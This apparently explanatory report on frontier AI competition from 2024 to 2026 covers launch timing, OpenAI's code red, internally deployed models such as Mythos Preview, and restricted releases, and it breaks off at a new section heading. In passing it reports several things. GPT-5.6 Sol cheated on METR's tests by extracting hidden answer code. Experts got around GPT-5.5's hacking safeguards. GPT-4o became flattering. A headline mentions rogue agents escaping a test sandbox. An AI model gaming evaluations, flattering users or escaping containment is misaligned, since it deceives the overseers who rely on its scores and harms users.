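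In the study, a model release counts the same whether or not it took the lead. The exposed companies also aren't the developers. The most exposed large company was AppLovin, which makes advertising software, while the chipmaker AMD was among the least exposed.

### What a share price can say about a lead

The fall in Nvidia's share price in January 2025 reflected investors' expectations about demand for computing rather than their view of whether DeepSeek had caught OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to many competing laboratories, so it can keep its sales when one customer overtakes another, but it can lose sales if all its customers find a way to use fewer chips.

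Investors also probably misjudged demand. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later. People seem to have used more AI because models became cheaper, and reasoning models use more tokens per task.

Share prices are more informative when a company does little except sell models. Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on Artificial Analysis's index until Kimi K3 came out, and then lost a third of its market value in two days. Kimi K3 was more expensive than Zhipu's model, so fear of a cheaper rival can't easily explain the fall. Investors probably thought Zhipu had lost its lead. Alibaba, which also makes strong open models but has many other businesses, fell only 0.7%.

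Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a share price to study in either episode. Taboga found that futures tied to their expected listings, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, fell by 5.0% and 1.8% around K3's release, but few people may have been trading them. Microsoft and Amazon own stakes in these laboratories, but the stakes are a small part of Microsoft's and Amazon's value.

Customers' spending provides a check on investors' opinions. In April 2026, open-weight models accounted for 48% of the tokens in Borri and colleagues' OpenRouter data but 15% of the spending. Closed models' share of spending had risen from 52% in January 2024 to 85%. OpenRouter's users include unusually many software developers, who can switch models easily, yet its users were still spending far more on closed models over a year after R1's release.

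## OpenAI's code red and launches minutes apart, 2024 to early 2026

On February 15, 2024, Google announced Gemini 1.5, a model that could read far more text at once than its competitors. Later that day, OpenAI showed the first videos from Sora, a video generator it didn't release to the public for almost ten months. OpenAI needed only finished clips for the announcement, so it could have picked almost any day. It may have picked that one because of Google's announcement, but the timing is the only evidence.

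Rival developers' launches fell close together many more times over the next two years. Companies that launch often will sometimes do so at nearly the same time by accident, so these overlaps were not necessarily all planned.

### Google and OpenAI in 2024

| Date in 2024 | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| February 15 | Previewed Sora | Announced Gemini 1.5 |
| May 13–14 | Launched GPT-4o (May 13) | Opened its I/O developer conference (May 14) |
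| December 9–16 | Released Sora (December 9) | Announced Veo 2, a competing video generator (December 16) |
| December 11 | Showed ChatGPT working in Apple's software | Launched Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| December 19–20 | Announced o3 (December 20) | Released a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 19) |

The May launches offer the best evidence that the timing was deliberate. Google had announced the date of I/O weeks ahead, while OpenAI gave only three days' notice of its own event, which it held the day before the conference. Only OpenAI, then, could have chosen its date in response to the other company's. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched at the event, gave free users several features that had required a subscription (Fortune, 2024). Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tried To Steal OpenAI's Thunder* (2024) treats it as obvious that OpenAI planned the date around I/O. It probably did,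 but nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

Google tried to get in first anyway, by posting a video in which Gemini answered questions about whatever a phone's camera was showing. Mann, in *Looks like Google tried to one-up OpenAI*, says the video went up about 30 minutes before OpenAI's livestream, while Search Engine Roundtable says about 45. Google could easily have timed the post to the minute, because it only had to upload a short demonstration.

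The launch of GPT-4o also appears to have cut into safety testing. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush a new test for catastrophic risks, because the company's leaders had already set a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The team finished testing in a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

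Many employees expected the model to pass but were still dismayed that the company treated its new safety procedure as an afterthought, the Sun Journal reported. Jan Leike resigned days after the launch, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

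The two sides therefore largely agree that OpenAI hurried, but disagree about whether this did any harm. The evidence for a link to Google is weaker, because the employees blamed the launch date but didn't explain why their leaders had chosen it. If OpenAI chose it to upstage I/O, it gave up some caution to get ahead of a rival by one day.

The overlapping launches in December are much weaker evidence. OpenAI had promised something new on each of the 12 weekdays from December 5 to December 20, a campaign it called "12 days of OpenAI", so any weekday launch by Google in that period would have overlapped with it. OpenAI announced o3 one day after Google released its reasoning model, but the o3 announcement also fell on the last day of the campaign, when a company would naturally present its best work.

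### Altman's two memos

A year later, OpenAI was worried about Google. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and GPT-5.1 on November 12, according to 9to5Mac. Six days later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which put OpenAI a little over two months behind on Epoch's index.

In a November memo to staff, which The Information obtained, Altman wrote that Google had "been doing excellent work recently", especially in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He expected "temporary economic headwinds" and a rough mood for a while. According to The Decoder, he also told researchers to keep working on very ambitious bets, even if OpenAI temporarily fell behind. OpenAI had reportedly struggled with pre-training itself, and a model code-named Shallotpeat was supposed to fix the problem.

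On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a code red in a memo and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, people familiar with the memo told Bloomberg (*OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). According to The Decoder, OpenAI postponed advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a morning briefing service called Pulse. It moved the resources to ChatGPT's behavior and, more urgently, to image generation, because Google had just released a very popular image model, Nano Banana Pro. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman also wanted to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks.

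Altman told staff in November to put up with being behind, and within weeks he reorganized the company to catch up. The two instructions don't quite contradict each other, since the first was mainly for researchers. Schechner and colleagues still saw the code red as Altman taking a side in an old dispute inside OpenAI over whether to prioritize popularity with consumers or great research.

The term "code red" is not strong evidence of alarm, because OpenAI had used it before, over DeepSeek and Claude (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025, *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race*). It belongs to a scale of urgency that runs from yellow through orange to red, and OpenAI had already declared a code orange over the quality of ChatGPT (Search Engine Land, *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*). The postponements are better evidence. OpenAI was counting on advertising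 to help it break even by 2030, and it probably would not have put off that income to fix ChatGPT unless it believed the product was in trouble.

ChatGPT's website had 5.8 billion visits in November 2025, more than four times Gemini's 1.4 billion. But visits to Gemini had risen 14% in a month, while visits to ChatGPT had fallen. One survey of business customers put Anthropic at 40% of the market, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%. OpenAI disputed those figures, pointing out that the survey came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

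Altman may also have wanted to focus the company, for reasons that had little to do with Google. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that other projects had been distracting the company and that the code red was good for the product. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, described it as a way to decide what could wait. An outside threat makes it easier to tell people to put their projects aside. This explanation also fits OpenAI's decision to begin winding down Sora altogether in 2026, reported in eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

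Still, the worry was real. In August 2026, Altman told Time that OpenAI had made missteps and that on pre-training "we fell behind where we wanted to be". He had little to gain from admitting this while OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for customers and capital.

As one remedy, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", such as the one-click ratings that people give to answers. This was risky because an earlier shift toward such feedback had helped make GPT-4o so flattering that critics said it worsened some users' mental illness. By late 2025, Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst of this problem and could benefit from people using ChatGPT more. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, he also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LMArena's. Eight months earlier, Meta had embarrassed itself by tuning a model to LMArena's ranking.

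### Whether GPT-5.2 came early

In his December 1 memo, Altman promised a new reasoning model for the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, Goldman reported. OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11. At the launch, Simo said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

By contrast, Tom Warren of The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the launch up to about December 9 because of pressure from competitors (Windows Central, *OpenAI is racing to give ChatGPT a flashy upgrade*, 2025). He was off by only two days, so his sources probably knew the company's plans.

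OpenAI didn't build the model in response to the code red. Outside customers had been testing it for several weeks by launch day, so a working version existed before the memo (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Its training data ran to the end of August 2025, eleven months later than that of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*), and OpenAI could not have added that much material in ten days.

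But a company that finishes a model in November can still choose whether to launch it on December 11 or just before Christmas. Simo denied that the code red had set the date. She also said that people shouldn't see GPT-5.2 as a direct response to Gemini 3, which is harder to reconcile with Warren's report. He relied on anonymous sources and she was defending her company, so neither account is beyond doubt. OpenAI probably did move the launch forward, but only by 20 days at most if the original date was later in December.

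Those days may have mattered to OpenAI's reputation, since they shortened the time in which Google could call its model the best. On GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, against 59.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. But on Epoch's index, GPT-5.2 Pro led Gemini 3 Pro by only two points.

The code red is perhaps more likely to have sped up the new image model that OpenAI launched on December 16. Altman had made image generation an urgent priority only 15 days earlier, although OpenAI must have been working on the model before then.

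### Two launches in one morning

OpenAI planned to end the code red in late January 2026 with another big product update. On February 5, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other computer work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same day.

yeasy (2026), in *Throne Wars*, a post on a personal blog, gives the most exact times. It has Anthropic publishing at 2 a.m. on February 6 in Beijing, which was 10 a.m. on February 5 in San Francisco, and OpenAI following 20 minutes later. A blog is weak support for a figure this precise. But the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026) also describes the two launches as coming "within minutes of each other", and Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) covered them together on the day. It is safe to say that the gap was well under an hour. The figure of 20 minutes is less certain.

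yeasy calls this a carefully orchestrated confrontation. For that to be true, one company would have needed to know the other's plans, or to have its own launch ready and publish as soon as the other did. The second is quite possible, because 20 minutes is more than enough time to put a finished announcement online.

OpenAI had another reason to launch that week. It had bought an advertisement for its Codex app during the Super Bowl, the American football final, on February 8, and would have wanted the newest version ready for a huge television audience whatever its rivals did. The advertisement could explain why OpenAI launched that week, but hardly why it launched at that exact minute.

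Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on Artificial Analysis's index, including the top score in terminal coding (programming by typed commands), before Artificial Analysis had finished testing OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* so reported the result but warned that OpenAI's model would probably pull ahead in coding. On the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, another test of this skill, GPT-5.3-Codex soon scored 75.1% and Anthropic's model between 69% and 70%. When launches come this close together, both companies can announce a record before the press can tell which one to believe.

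### How often launches would collide by chance

Suppose that OpenAI launches models at random, at an average rate of r a day, and that a rival picks its own dates without regard to OpenAI's. The window from k days before the rival's launch to k days after it is 2k days long, so on average it contains 2kr OpenAI launches. For random events, the chance of finding none in the window is exp(−2kr), which gives

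chance of at least one OpenAI launch within k days = 1 − exp(−2kr).

In *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), the Hindi news site Amar Ujala counted 14 OpenAI models in the 322 days from January 1 to November 18, 2026, or one every 23 days. At that rate, a rival that launches on a random date in 2026 has about an 8% chance of landing within one day of an OpenAI launch (k = 1), calculated as 1 − exp(−2 × 14 ÷ 322).

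The count of 14 is too high for this purpose because it includes variants of the same model. GPT-5.6, for example, appears three times, as Sol, Terra and Luna. If OpenAI released the variants of each version on the same day wherever the list allows, the 14 models came out on eight days, and the chance falls to about 5%.

Companies also avoid launching on weekends. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5 all came out on a Thursday. If both companies launch only on some days of the week, their launches will coincide more often. The table shows the chance that a single rival launch falls on the same date as an OpenAI launch.

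| OpenAI launch days in the period | Any day of the week | Monday to Friday | Tuesday to Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| 14 | 4.3% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

These figures apply to a single launch chosen in advance, but people noticed Claude Opus 4.6 because its launch coincided with an OpenAI launch. They would have noticed the same coincidence for any of the 12 models that Amar Ujala credits to Anthropic in the same period. With 14 OpenAI launches at random times, the chance that at least one of the 12 falls within a day of an OpenAI launch is 65%. Even with eight OpenAI launch days, it is 45%.

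The expected number of close launches rises further when more companies are included. Google had released 11 models by that count and Meta seven. If all 44 launches by the four companies were independent and spread evenly, about four pairs from different companies would fall within a day of each other by chance. Counting variants of the same model as one launch would reduce that number, perhaps to one or two. By November 2026, when the same four companies had released 12 models in six weeks, close launches were hard to avoid.

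A gap of 20 minutes or less is much less likely, although the odds are higher because American companies tend to make announcements in the morning, California time. If two companies launch on the same day, each at a random moment in the same four-hour period, the chance that they launch within 20 minutes of each other is 1 − (11/12)², or 16%. Combined with the Monday-to-Friday figures, this gives a 6% to 11% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would have launched that close together at least once by November 18.

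That is low enough to make planning the more likely explanation for February 5, but not low enough to be confident in it. The formula also can't distinguish one company timing its launch around its rival's from both companies timing theirs around the same event. If each wanted to launch before the Super Bowl, their dates would cluster even if neither knew the other's plans.

Longer gaps between launches are more likely to be coincidence. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, one week after Anthropic's latest model. OpenAI released 14 models in 322 days, and at that rate the chance of an OpenAI launch within a week of any given date is 46%, so this gap is not evidence that OpenAI was reacting to Anthropic.

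The timing of GPT-4o's launch looks more deliberate under this test. OpenAI released a major model only about every 103 days in 2024, so the chance of one landing within a day of Google I/O was about 2%. Google held only one such conference a year, so there were fewer possible overlaps from which to pick out a striking one. OpenAI also knew Google's date when it announced its own, which is consistent with deliberate timing.

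### Why the gaps between releases shrank

The 103-day figure comes from *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026). It uses the release dates of 67 major text and reasoning models from seven developers, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Kimi K3 in July 2026, and counts models that a company launched together as one release.

| Year | Releases | Average gap, all seven | OpenAI's average gap | Anthropic's average gap |
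|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 | 38 days | – | – |
| 2024 | 12 | 29 days | 103 days | 116 days |
| 2025 | 24 | 14 days | 52 days | 55 days |
| 2026, to July 16 | 23 | 8 days | 35 days | 29 days |

The data omits at least one release. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Muse Spark came out in April 2026. Including it would slightly shorten the industry's latest gap and wouldn't change the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic.

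New competitors don't explain why the gap between model releases fell from 29 days to eight, although Segreto attributes much of the industry's acceleration to them. In his data, OpenAI and Anthropic made roughly half of all releases in both 2024 and 2026, and their releases became three and four times as frequent over that time. Having many companies only explains why a new model appears every eight days when no single company releases one that often.

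Smaller updates explain more of it. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, with no clear acceleration. A company that kept up with the best score would gain about 4.2 points per model if it released one every 103 days, and about 1.4 if it released one every 35 days. So developers have mostly been spreading the same rate of progress over more releases. Segreto notes that they can make this change only once, which is a good reason to distrust any forecast that extends the trend to a new model every day.

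A 1.4-point gain is also well within that index's margin of error for a single model, so two developers can take turns claiming to have the world's best model based on improvements that outsiders can barely measure.

Faster development may have contributed too. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI claimed that the model was "instrumental in creating itself", because engineers used early versions to find faults in its training and manage its deployment. That is plausible, and it would shorten the time between models even without pressure from a rival. But OpenAI didn't say how much time this saved, and the claim also advertised a product it was selling to programmers.

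Shared dates can cluster releases without making them more frequent over a year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, 2026) describes a wave of models around the Lunar New Year in February 2026 and traces the habit of releasing models then to the attention that DeepSeek's R1 received around the holiday a year earlier. One wave is weak evidence of a pattern, though an anniversary like this could well lead several Chinese developers to release models in the same fortnight.

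Rivalry is the explanation people in the industry mention most, and it probably does account for the smaller releases. A developer that saves its improvements for one big launch looks worse than it is in the meantime, because its rivals' newer models rank above its own. Segreto's claim that any laboratory that slows down will lose its developer customers within a quarter is too strong. By his own figures, Google's average gap between releases grew in 2026, when it had as many rivals as anyone, and it was still one of the leading developers at the end of the year.

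A company can also meet a competitive deadline by releasing a model in stages. Paying subscribers could use GPT-5.5 on the day OpenAI launched it, but developers had to wait to build it into their own products while the company finished extra protections against cyberattacks.

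## Unreleased models and claims about hidden leads, April to August 2026

Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for 58 days when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a model with similar hacking skills, on April 23, 2026. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but decided not to sell it to the general public, so anyone who judged the company by its products on sale would have underestimated its best model.

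### Why a model can exist for months before release

After the main part of a model's training, a developer still has to teach the model to follow instructions, test it for dangerous abilities, build safeguards and find enough computing power to serve customers. Staff often start using the model in the meantime. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release.

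*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes models that are merely unreleased from those that do privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or producing training data. This distinction matters to competition between developers because an unreleased model can help its developer build the next one only if it is in use.

These are the best-dated cases:

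| Model | Counting from | Counting to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of main training, August 2022 | Release, March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Earliest known date of the project, November 2023 | Release, September 12, 2024 | About 10 months |
| Mythos Preview | First use by staff, February 24, 2026 | Announcement, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |

The gaps aren't strictly comparable because they start at different stages. The gap for o1 is probably overstated, since OpenAI may have had only a promising method in November 2023, not a finished model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) adds that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 appear to have been used internally before release, but it doesn't say for how long.

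*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates how much information insiders gain. Buck is an outside researcher with many contacts in the industry. His median guess was that joining a frontier developer would teach him as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, which was similar to the median view of the company staff he asked.

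This guess is about information useful for safety, so it only roughly indicates the difference in capability. Buck thinks employees now learn about new capabilities not much sooner than outsiders do, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. The gap in capability could therefore be shorter than 2.5 months.

Even a short gap can change who is ahead. On Epoch's index, 2.5 months of progress are worth about 3 points, more than the gap between first and second place in September 2026. But the company in first place has unreleased models too. For two companies, A and B,

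A's internal lead = A's public lead + A's internal-public gap − B's internal-public gap.

Suppose company A's released model leads company B's by 2 points, and A's best internal model is six weeks, or 1.7 points, ahead of its released one. If B's internal model is 2.5 months, or 3.1 points, ahead of its released one, A's actual lead is only 0.6 points. If B's is four months, or 5 points, ahead, B leads by 1.3. A public ranking is therefore most misleading when two companies differ in how long they wait before releasing a model.

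Companies also differ in the kind of model they are willing to release. In late 2025, OpenAI seemed to dominate a chart of the longest tasks that AI models could complete. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* called this misleading, because OpenAI released models that took many minutes to answer, while Anthropic and Google rarely did. CivAI had no doubt that both rivals had such models internally, which is a reasonable guess, but it couldn't know how good those models were.

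Governments have much the same problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators can't independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do, so they would already need that information to know what to ask for. This secrecy also complicates any agreement to slow down, since no company could be sure how strong its rivals' hidden models were.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

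In the system card for Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported "a striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Anthropic said it did not make the model generally available because the leap was so large. The main worry was hacking, because the model was very good at finding unknown software flaws and working out how to exploit them.

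Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organizations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems, a program it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase among the partners. More than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access, according to the investment site Longport.

OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019 by releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI delayed GPT-2 as a general precaution, while Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

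OpenAI restricted what customers could do with GPT-5.5, but not who could buy it. It trained the model to refuse worrying requests about hacking, and answered them only for vetted users. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a way around these safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

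### A sacrifice or an advertisement

Anthropic's restricted launch can look like a safety measure that cost it money. The company refused to sell the product to most of the businesses that would have paid a lot for it, and it promised its partners up to $100 million in free use.

Altman disagreed, and on the podcast Core Memory in April he called such talk "fear-based marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter. If he was right, Anthropic was advertising a lead that customers could not check. Altman was not a neutral judge, since his company was about to launch a competing product.

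His point still has some merit, because Anthropic gave up less than it seems. Longport reported that Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing's members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free period. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.8, according to Taboga's price list. A model this expensive may also need more computing power than Anthropic could spare for the general public. The pseudonymous commentator roon, quoted in Transformer, wrote that Anthropic's main problem was that everyone wanted Claude. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers, it lost little by turning them away.

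But the launch would have been a reckless bluff. Google, which competes directly with Anthropic, and Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, both got to use Mythos Preview and would have noticed if it was ordinary. Customers and investors without access couldn't check Anthropic's claims, but these two companies could, and they were among those best placed to expose a false one.

Anthropic also said, in a passage that Willison reproduces, that it wanted to sell models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, which it would try first on a weaker model. Willison, an independent developer with no access to the model, found the security risks credible and the delay a reasonable trade-off. In early June, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. Anthropic (2026) gave the model's powerful capabilities as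 the reason for the split. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, well under half the price planned for Mythos Preview.

The general public therefore waited about two months for a model of this class. The wait fits the safety explanation well, because a company that only wanted publicity would not have needed to announce a condition and then meet it. It doesn't rule out advertising as a motive, since Anthropic could expect the restriction to impress people whatever its reasons.

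### What ten runs can show

AISI tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer. Each model completed it in 3 of 10 runs. A newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos completed it in 6 of 10.

It is tempting to conclude that the newer checkpoint was twice as good. Fisher's exact test shows how easily luck could have produced the difference. The two versions of Mythos had nine successes between them in 20 runs. If they were equally skilled, the nine successes would be spread over the 20 runs at random, and the chance that exactly k of them fell to the older version would be

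C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) ÷ C(20, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 3 this gives 120 × 210 ÷ 167,960, or 15%. Adding the chances of 2, 1 and 0 successes brings it to 18.5%. A result this lopsided in favor of the older version is just as likely, so the total is 37% (p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want less than 5% before they call a difference real. AISI would have needed about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%.

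The tie between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is also weak evidence. A model that succeeds in 3 out of 10 runs could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so one of the two could be much better than the other.

The test is more useful as evidence of danger. A body with no commercial stake had confirmed that two models from different companies could sometimes finish an attack that would take an expert 20 hours. This supports Anthropic's stated reason for caution. OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering the public a model with comparable skills, protected by safeguards that nobody outside its own testing program had verified in their final form.

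The timing of OpenAI's result on AISI's simulation does not support the idea that Anthropic had a long lead. Anthropic reportedly expected rivals to need 6 to 18 months to reach similar hacking skills, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* (2026), but OpenAI had a comparable result 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI may even have been using GPT-5.5 internally on the day of the announcement, in which case the lead that people inferred from it hardly existed.

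But the simulation covers only one kind of hacking, and Mythos Preview's most alarming skill was exploiting unknown flaws. The first sign that OpenAI had caught up at this came on June 26, when it claimed that its next model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of that skill. On that evidence, the lead lasted at most about 11 weeks from Mythos Preview's announcement, well short of six months.

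### A launch that Washington delayed

OpenAI also restricted access to its next model, GPT-5.6. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. It was apparently the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

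Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Publicly, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had shared the names of its first partners with the government, which sounds more like notification than approval. It also says that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them.

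OpenAI had no obvious competitive reason to want the delay, since Fable 5 was already on sale and faced less competition while OpenAI's model stayed in limited preview. OpenAI had the model ready, but officials had asked it to wait. Somebody who looked only at the dates could have wrongly concluded that OpenAI was struggling to respond to Anthropic. The delay was probably short, as OpenAI promised general availability within weeks and ifeng's *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) puts the release about a month after Fable 5's.

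A government request may also make a model look further ahead than it is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the new family, before its general release. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

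| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol, the first model that the government asked a company to hold back, was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. It based this conclusion on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

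METR had access that most outsiders never get, including to Sol's raw reasoning, but still couldn't tell whether the model's time horizon was half a day or several weeks of work. METR's independence was also limited, because OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report, though METR says they didn't change its conclusions.

### Whether laboratories keep models in reserve

The suspicion that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve is based on how soon Claude Opus 5 followed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Taboga says the order of events is consistent with the idea but that "no public evidence confirms it".

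Anthropic can't have trained Opus 5 in a few days, so the model must have existed when Kimi K3 came out. But every developer has a nearly finished model some of the time, so this is very little evidence for the reserve hypothesis, which is that a company with a model ready to release waits for a rival to act first.

The timing could easily be a coincidence. At Anthropic's average 2026 rate of one major release every 29 days, the chance of a launch in the ten days after any given date is 29%. Commentators would presumably have noticed an OpenAI launch just as quickly, and the chance that at least one of the two companies would launch in those ten days is 47%.

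Anthropic's behavior in April also counts against the hypothesis. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which was stronger than anything it was selling. This was the ideal time to release a model held in reserve, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release in response, and that Anthropic might have released a safer model immediately.

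A company that holds back a finished model earns nothing from customers for it, and the model may be out of date within weeks. Buck and Anders think OpenAI can probably no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. They expect this to change if one company gets far enough ahead, perhaps because its AI systems are speeding up its own research. That company would have less need to impress customers and more reason to keep its best model to itself.

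*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that of 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth thought they would release them. One interviewee described a company that trains a large model, never sells it, and uses it to teach smaller, cheaper ones. Such a company would have a permanent hidden lead without timing its launches around rivals. The sample is too small to represent the field, and the interviewees were predicting the future, so their answers are not evidence that any company had such a model in reserve in July.

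### Altman's admission

Altman admitted in a late August TIME cover story that OpenAI had fallen behind on pre-training. Alex Heath, who wrote the story, had spent two weeks at the company's headquarters. Altman told him that OpenAI was also behind where it wanted to be on product direction, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026).

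Altman was comparing OpenAI with its own plans, and he didn't say that its models were worse than Anthropic's. ifeng reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TIME that OpenAI's models had led on coding benchmarks all along. Both statements can be true, because good later training can make up for weaker pre-training. Brockman's is less reliable, since it helped sell OpenAI's coding tools, while Altman had little to gain from his.

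By then, though, the product problem would have been hard to deny. According to eWeek, TIME put Anthropic's annualized revenue at over $65 billion and OpenAI's at about $40 billion. The remark about pre-training is more informative, because outsiders could only have guessed as much from OpenAI's releases.

The same article also included large claims about models that readers couldn't use. OpenAI demonstrated its upcoming model, Astra, by having 16 AI agents work together on a research-level mathematics problem. Altman said he expected it to be the first model that could invent new things in a meaningful way. He also predicted that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would be willing to call AGI (artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of what people can). Outsiders could test Astra once it came out in September, but they couldn't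 independently check Altman's prediction, since he would decide both what counted as AGI and whether anyone else saw the system.

### The trade in rumors

People without access to unreleased models try to guess what is coming. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes how a rumor usually spreads on X. An account called "leo", with more than 34,000 followers, posts a leak. "Chubby", an account run by Kim Isenberg with more than 130,000 followers, passes it on, and then investors and writers add their own theories. Another well-known source, Tibor Blaho, finds traces of unreleased features by taking software apart.

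Some of these rumors were accurate. That summer, people noticed signs that Anthropic was testing a successor to Fable 5 on some accounts, probably called Fable 5.1, and Anthropic later released a model with that name. Other rumors are impossible to check. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorized that Anthropic had already trained Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3, and news accounts repeated this with siren emojis. Some people waiting for Astra used numerology to predict its release date.

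A rumor about a hidden model can give its developer a reputation for being ahead even if the company claims nothing. Rivals pay attention too, as OpenAI may have done with the rumor about Claude in 2022. Buck and Anders say some companies are good at following gossip about their competitors, and friends at one laboratory are often a good source of news about another. But the gossip doesn't reach everyone. Buck had heard that while OpenAI was keeping quiet about its reasoning method, it wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about it.

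## Safety rules and pauses that depend on rivals, 2018–2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tied some of their safety rules to what rivals do, even though developers learn about each other's unreleased models partly through gossip. In 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival was about to build AGI first. In 2025, it reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has required itself to follow its strictest recommendations only when it is confident that other developers are following them too.

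### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

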